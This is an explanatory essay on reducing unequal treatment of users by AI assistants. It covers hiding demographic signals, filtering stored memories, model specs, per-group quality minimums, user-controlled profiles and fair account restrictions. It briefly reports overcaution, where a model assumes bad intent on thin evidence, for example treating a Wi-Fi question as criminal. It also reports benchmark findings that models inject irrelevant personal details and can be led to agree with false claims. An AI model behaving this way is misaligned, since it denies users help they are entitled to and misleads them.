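If an assistant gives bricklayers worse advice than accountants, its developer can start by hiding users' jobs from the model. This may not close the gap, because a bricklayer's messages can reveal his trade without naming it. Developers can also control which memories reach the model, set a minimum standard for its answers, and limit what a judgement about an account can affect.

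### Withholding information from the model

A model cannot act on a fact it does not receive, but other facts often reveal it. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) had 20 language models choose between a man and a woman for a benefit such as a promotion or a mortgage. The models received every pair of documents twice, with the genders swapped the second time, so neither sex had better qualifications overall. They chose the woman in 56.4 per cent of nearly 24,000 decisions.

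Rozado then deleted the line stating each person's gender but left the first names, and the models still chose the woman in 54.1 per cent of cases. The gap between women and men shrank by only about a third, from 12.8 percentage points to 8.2. In a similar test, deleting the stated ethnicity removed the difference between groups even though the names remained, but that difference was already tiny.

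A developer can also delete names, but finding the signal that causes the difference helps most. In the flight experiment, that signal was the user's finances, but the agents had no other reliable clue to wealth. Alavi and Nozari's shopping agent had other clues, and it still revealed most of what a buyer would pay when the buyer's description contained no financial language. The developer therefore has to remove both the decisive signal and its likely proxies, then repeat the audit.

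Some signals cannot be removed cleanly. Joel's dialect, for example, is part of his message. Software could rewrite the message in standard English before the model reads it, but this might change his meaning, and he might reasonably resent being rewritten.

Withholding personal details from the model also removes information that helps the user, such as Hanna's pregnancy when she asks about ibuprofen. Audits still need group data, so Rozado recommends hiding demographic details from the model but tracking results by group. This requires developers to store those details where the model cannot read them.

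### Using a memory only when the request needs it

A relevance filter sits between the memory store and the model. The store returns the notes closest in meaning to the request, and the filter selects which ones to pass to the model. The filter matters because a similarity search usually returns its best matches even when none is relevant.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured how badly assistants do without a good filter. Its 1,700 test items were built from 20 people's long conversations. In some, the question has nothing to do with the user's memories, as when someone who usually talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS. Others test whether the assistant can be led to agree with a false claim, or whether it gives nearly the same answer to different questions. The table shows results for GPT-4o mini with no memory and with four memory systems. Higher scores are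 better in every column. The last column comes from LoCoMo, a separate test of how well an assistant recalls what a user has said.

| Memory system | Leaves out personal details when the question is unrelated | OP-Bench overall | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 83.1 | – |
| Simple retrieval | 77.6 | 56.0 | 48.7 |
| Mem0 | 48.2 | 46.3 | 6.1 |
| MemU | 38.0 | 40.5 | 56.8 |
| MemOS | 42.7 | 41.9 | 77.9 |

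MemOS had the best recall but often brought up personal details for no reason, while Mem0 did badly on both tests. Across all the models and memory systems, adding memory lowered the OP-Bench score by 26 to 61 per cent. Internal measurements showed that the models put more than twice as much weight on the stored notes as on the question, even after adjusting for length.

Hu and colleagues then tried several ways of filtering or condensing the notes. The more effective ones raised GPT-4o mini's OP-Bench scores by up to 20 per cent but lowered recall by up to 8.5 per cent. The others kept recall steady but raised scores by at most 6.7 per cent. A 20 per cent gain would raise the score for simple retrieval from 56 to 67, still below the score of 83 without memory. However, about half of OP-Bench measures repetition, which annoys users but is seldom unfair to them.

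*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness, measured with a benchmark called RPEval. Each request comes with a stored preference, and the model must decide whether to ignore it, use it alongside general suggestions, or let it determine the answer. People correctly ignored irrelevant preferences 86 per cent of the time. The four models did so 6 to 38 per cent of the time, although the researchers had told them to consider whether each preference applied. When a request came with several preferences, people judged all of them correctly in 73 per cent of cases, while no model did so in more than 6 per cent.

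Feng and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. With a single preference, GPT-5 was right 12 per cent of the time, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, did worst.

Their proposed remedy, RP-Reasoner, estimates what the user would have typed if they had wanted the preference taken into account. Suppose someone who likes music with a strong beat asks for something to fall asleep to. If they had wanted drums at bedtime, they would probably have mentioned it. For a request q and memories m, the method looks for the most probable intention i, using

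P(i | q, m) ∝ P(q | i, m) × P(i | m).

The first term on the right is the probability that a user with that intention would phrase the request this way. The second is how plausible the intention is, given the memories. A language model cannot estimate these probabilities reliably, so RP-Reasoner ranks the possible intentions on each term, adds the two ranks and picks the intention with the lowest total. In the bedtime example, calm music might rank first on phrasing and second on plausibility, for a total of 3. Drum music might rank third on phrasing and first on plausibility, for a total of 4, so the assistant would play calm music.

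On RPEval requests with several preferences, RP-Reasoner raised the share of fully correct cases from 1 to 24 per cent. Feng and colleagues also tested it on error cases from a large commercial assistant, where it handled 73 per cent fully correctly, compared with 48 per cent for an ordinary prompt and 13 per cent for a simple instruction to check whether each memory applied. Their report that RP-Reasoner resolved about 80 per cent of these cases overstates the improvement, because the ordinary prompt already handled nearly half of them fully correctly. The method needs extra computation before each answer, and it sometimes ignores a preference that the user wanted the assistant to use.

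Neither benchmark compares groups of users, so a good filter could still leave one group with worse answers. It would at least reduce the number of irrelevant facts that can affect those answers. But an overly strict filter could drop the note about Hanna's pregnancy. The filter should therefore include a health fact if its relevance is unclear and the question is medical, but leave it out if the question is about work or travel.

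### Written rules and thin evidence

Companies also write rules about how their models should treat users and train the models to follow these rules. According to KIberblick, OpenAI tells its models in the October 2026 Model Spec not to use or mention context "merely because it is available". Models should also answer fully and correctly when asked how they used someone's context, and should not claim to have deleted something unless they know it is gone.

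An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), made two broader commitments. OpenAI would not allow anyone to use its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion", and people using ChatGPT should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. The second is closer to a rule about fairness between users, because it sets a minimum level of access for everyone, whatever their plan or profile.

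Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, lists assuming bad intent on thin evidence as one way Claude can be too cautious. Anthropic also warns Claude against unfounded assumptions about a user's age. One question about breaking into a Wi-Fi network isn't enough to treat a user such as Joel as a criminal, since he may have forgotten his own password.

Rules like these settle easy cases better than hard ones. Mowshowitz complains that many new examples in OpenAI's Spec have obvious answers, so a model learns little from them about difficult situations. In one example KIberblick describes, an agent that pays bills automatically should ask before paying one whose bank details have changed, which hardly anyone would dispute. It is much harder to say whether a note about Hanna's debts should affect the career advice she gets.

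The legal scholar Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, objects that Anthropic addresses the document primarily to Claude and underplays the effects on individuals. It describes how Claude should behave but gives a user who thinks Claude has misjudged her no procedure for complaining.

OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that their models do not always behave as the documents describe. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well OpenAI's models follow its Spec. To detect unequal treatment, such tests would need to repeat each case with different kinds of users, because a model could follow a rule well on average and still break it more often for one group.

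Developers can more easily enforce a rule against conclusions based on weak evidence before the system saves them. Zhang, Liu and August trained a small classifier on people's judgements of the attributes that a language model had extracted from conversations. The classifier flagged 93 per cent of the attributes that people found doubtful or wrong, though about four in ten of its warnings were false alarms. With carefully written instructions, GPT-5.4 flagged 97 per cent, but more than half of its warnings were false alarms.

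False alarms do little harm if the system revises a flagged entry instead of deleting it. For example, it can change "User is learning French" to "User once asked for a French translation". In a small test on 250 attributes, revising the doubtful ones raised the share that people accepted from 58 per cent to more than 90 per cent. This check has some of the best evidence of any remedy for false profiles, relative to the effort it takes.

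### A minimum quality for every group

A developer can refuse to release a model until every group gets good answers at a set minimum rate, for example to at least 85 per cent of tenancy questions. This has an advantage over limiting the gap between groups, because a developer could meet that limit by making the best answers worse. If accountants get good answers 95 per cent of the time and bricklayers 88 per cent, giving accountants worse answers would close the gap without helping anyone.

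Test results depend partly on chance, so the developer needs a margin. If a share q of n answers is good, a cautious estimate of the true share is

L = q − 1.64 × √(q(1 − q) / n),

and the group passes if L is at least 0.85. A group with 88 per cent good answers passes if the developer tested 500 of them, because L is then about 0.856. With only 100 answers, L is about 0.827 and the group fails.

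The main drawback is the amount of testing required. A model that truly gives a group 88 per cent good answers would pass a 500-answer test about 63 per cent of the time. With ten such groups, it would pass for all of them only about once in 100 attempts. With 2,000 answers per group, the chance of passing for all ten rises to roughly nine in ten.

The developer should apply the minimum to each kind of task separately, because an overall average can hide a serious bias, as it did at the hiring company pymetrics. A model can still rank users while meeting the minimum. For example, a model that gave good answers to accountants 99 per cent of the time and to everyone else 86 per cent of the time would pass on every task, so the developer also has to check whether the same groups always come last. The test also does not protect people who belong to no group on the developer's list.

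### Profiles that users control

A user who can read and correct a profile can remove a false entry before it does much damage. Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), the report of a workshop the institute organised with Amazon's cloud business and two foundations, proposes also moving the profile out of the assistant. The user would control a store of readable entries, each marked with its source, date and degree of confidence. An assistant would have to request information from a separate program, which would release only what the task needed and the user had permitted. A log would record which assistants had read or changed an entry.

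In the workshop's example, a pupil called Alice switches maths apps and lets the new one read part of her profile. It shows that she has nearly mastered linear equations (a score of 0.92), struggles with word problems (0.48) and likes to begin with worked examples. The new app can use this from the first day. A portable profile would similarly make it easier for Hanna to leave an assistant that served her badly, because she would not have to explain her circumstances again.

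Moving a profile to another app can also spread a mistaken judgement. If Alice was ill when she did the word problems, the second app starts with the first app's mistake. Stanford HAI wants such systems to keep what users declare separate from what a model infers, and to restrict secondary uses. It would be safer still to leave inferences out of a transfer unless Alice chooses to include them. Landlords and employers might also press people to hand over their profiles, and anyone who refused could look suspicious.

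No trial has yet shown that this proposal reduces unequal treatment. Earlier attempts to give people their own data stores struggled because users had to arrange hosting and few services supported the stores. Stanford HAI also concedes that the companies best able to build detailed profiles benefit most from keeping them in-house.

Control also has the weakness of leaving the work to the user. ChatGPT wrote nearly all the entries in Dash and colleagues' collection without being asked, so many people may not know they have entries to check. An assistant can reduce this work by checking a fact with the user when it matters. If Hanna asks about ibuprofen a year after mentioning her pregnancy, asking whether she is still pregnant would help her more than a settings page.

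### Safeguards for restricted accounts

Some restrictions on accounts are reasonable, as with the checks on people who want help finding security flaws. Developers can make such restrictions fairer with five safeguards:

- **Published criteria** let people see in advance what they have to prove. The company should publish its error rates as well.
- **Notice** should identify the restriction, the rule behind it and, where this is safe, the request that led to it.
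- **An appeal** should go to a person who can see the evidence and reverse the decision. Rozado also recommends clear ways to challenge unfair decisions. Staff time makes this costly, and attackers will appeal too.
- **Expiry** ends a restriction after a fixed period unless there is new evidence.
- **A bar on other uses** keeps a safety flag out of every decision except the one that justified it.

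Expiry matters more than it might seem. Suppose a system wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of honest users each month, at random. If flags never expire, the share of honest users with at least one after five years is

1 − 0.995⁶⁰ ≈ 26 per cent.

If each flag lasts three months, only about 1.5 per cent of users have one at any time. Real errors are less random than this assumes, so a smaller number of people would probably be flagged repeatedly. That is a good reason to review repeated flags by hand. A patient attacker can wait for a flag to expire, so a company could reasonably keep a restriction longer when a human reviewer has confirmed serious misuse, and let unconfirmed suspicions expire sooner.

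A company that wants its errors to fall fairly on different groups still has to choose what fair means. In the earlier example of age prediction, the system recognises 90 per cent of teenagers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of adults. Suppose the owners of those 1,000 accounts, including 100 teenagers, mostly discuss work, while the owners of another 1,000 accounts, including 500 teenagers, mostly discuss games.

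| | Teenagers flagged | Adults flagged | Share of flagged accounts that belong to adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly work | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| Mostly games | 450 | 25 | 5% |

Adults in both groups are equally likely to be wrongly flagged, but a flag is far less reliable for someone who mostly discusses work. The company could make flags equally reliable only by treating adults in the two groups differently. Rozado notes that this conflict is mathematically unavoidable when groups differ in this way, unless the predictions are perfect. A quick, easy appeal makes the choice less important because it reduces the harm of an error in either group.

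### Same answer, equal quality or extra help

People also disagree about what equal treatment should achieve. Rozado contrasts individual fairness, which treats people alike regardless of their group, with group fairness, which may treat them differently so that groups get more equal results. An assistant could give everyone the same answer, give answers that serve everyone equally well, or give extra help to people who are worse off.

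Suppose two pupils, Maja and Amir, ask an assistant how to solve word problems about percentages. Maja scored 70 on the last test. Amir scored 40, and he began learning the language his class is taught in only a year ago. Their school has paid for 12 worked examples between them, and each example that a pupil understands adds 2 points to that pupil's next score.

| Rule | Maja gets | Amir gets | Maja's next score | Amir's next score | Gap |
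|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 6 examples | The same 6, of which he understands 2 | 82 | 44 | 38 |
| Equal quality | 6 examples | 6 examples in simpler language | 82 | 52 | 30 |
| Extra help | 3 examples | 9 examples in simpler language | 76 | 58 | 18 |

Giving Amir and Maja the same answer widens the gap between them, while giving them answers of equal quality leaves it at 30 points. Giving Amir extra help narrows the gap, but Maja gains 6 fewer points than under either of the other rules. If the examples were unlimited, Amir could have nine without taking any from Maja, and much of the conflict would disappear.

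Anyone can check that answers are identical, and the assistant needs no information about the pupils to give them. But Amir cannot follow most of the text. Supporters of extra help can point out that he has further to catch up and may fail the course without it. Maja could reply that she asked the same question and has done nothing to deserve fewer examples.

Extra help also requires the assistant to know who is further behind. The rule that helps the weakest pupil most therefore requires the most detailed evaluation of both pupils, and someone could later use the same ranking to favour the strongest. Using group membership instead would be worse. If every pupil with a foreign-sounding name got simpler explanations, fluent speakers would get answers meant for Amir. To give Amir answers of equal quality, the assistant only needs to know that simpler language helps him, and he can say that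 himself.

For a general assistant, the best default is to give every user the same quality of help. Its users are strangers with separate requests, and nobody has given the company the job of shifting help from one user to another. A school has that job, and it can openly decide to give Amir more help. Identical wording still makes sense for a few things, such as an emergency number or the steps for appealing a ban.

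### A design for one assistant

Suppose a company builds an assistant called Tern, which remembers its users, can search their email and restricts some accounts. The company aims to serve all users equally well and limits what each kind of data can be used for.

| Data | May affect | May not affect | Lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts the user has stated or confirmed | Answers that depend on them | Access, prices or unrelated advice | Until the user deletes them, with checks on facts that change |
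| Guesses about the user | Whether Tern asks a question | Anything else | For the conversation |
| Email and files | The task for which the user opened them | Other recommendations | For the task |
| Age | Content and features unsuitable for minors | The quality of other answers | Until the user proves a different age |
| Payment | Message limits and choice of model | Safety-critical information | As long as the plan |
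| Suspected misuse | Requests in the same risky field | Everything else | 90 days, unless a person confirms it |
| Signs that the user may be in danger | Answers where they affect the user's safety | Access, prices or unrelated advice | 30 days |
| Group data from volunteers | Audits | Anyone's answers | Until the audit ends |

Ordinary software enforces the table by controlling what the model receives. A written instruction to ignore irrelevant facts would be easier to add, but the models tested in RPEval mostly did not follow one.

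When Hanna asks about ibuprofen, the filter finds a note that she was four months pregnant in June. It passes the note on because the answer depends on her pregnancy, and Tern checks whether the note is still current before giving advice. When she later asks what salary to request, the filter withholds the note from the model. If she asks for the cheapest flight, a program sorts the flights by price, and Tern cannot open her tax return to decide what "cheapest" means for her.

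Joel's questions about Wi-Fi networks have led to a flag for suspected misuse. Tern tells him which question caused it, when it will expire and how to appeal. Until the flag expires, a stricter check runs on his questions about computer security. The software that answers his medical questions or looks for a flat cannot read the flag.

Tern stores Joel's message about self-harm separately, so the message can still affect an answer about painkillers. If he was only writing a story, he gets an unnecessarily careful answer and can correct the mistake.

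These limits make Tern somewhat less convenient. It asks more questions than an assistant that acts on its guesses, and it will sometimes fail to mention a useful connection between two parts of someone's life. Separate stores and regular audits also cost money that a small company may struggle to find.

The table cannot keep Joel's spelling and dialect from the model, because they are part of what he writes. The company therefore tests the same requests in several dialects before each release. If the results for any dialect fall below the minimum on any kind of task, the company does not release the model.
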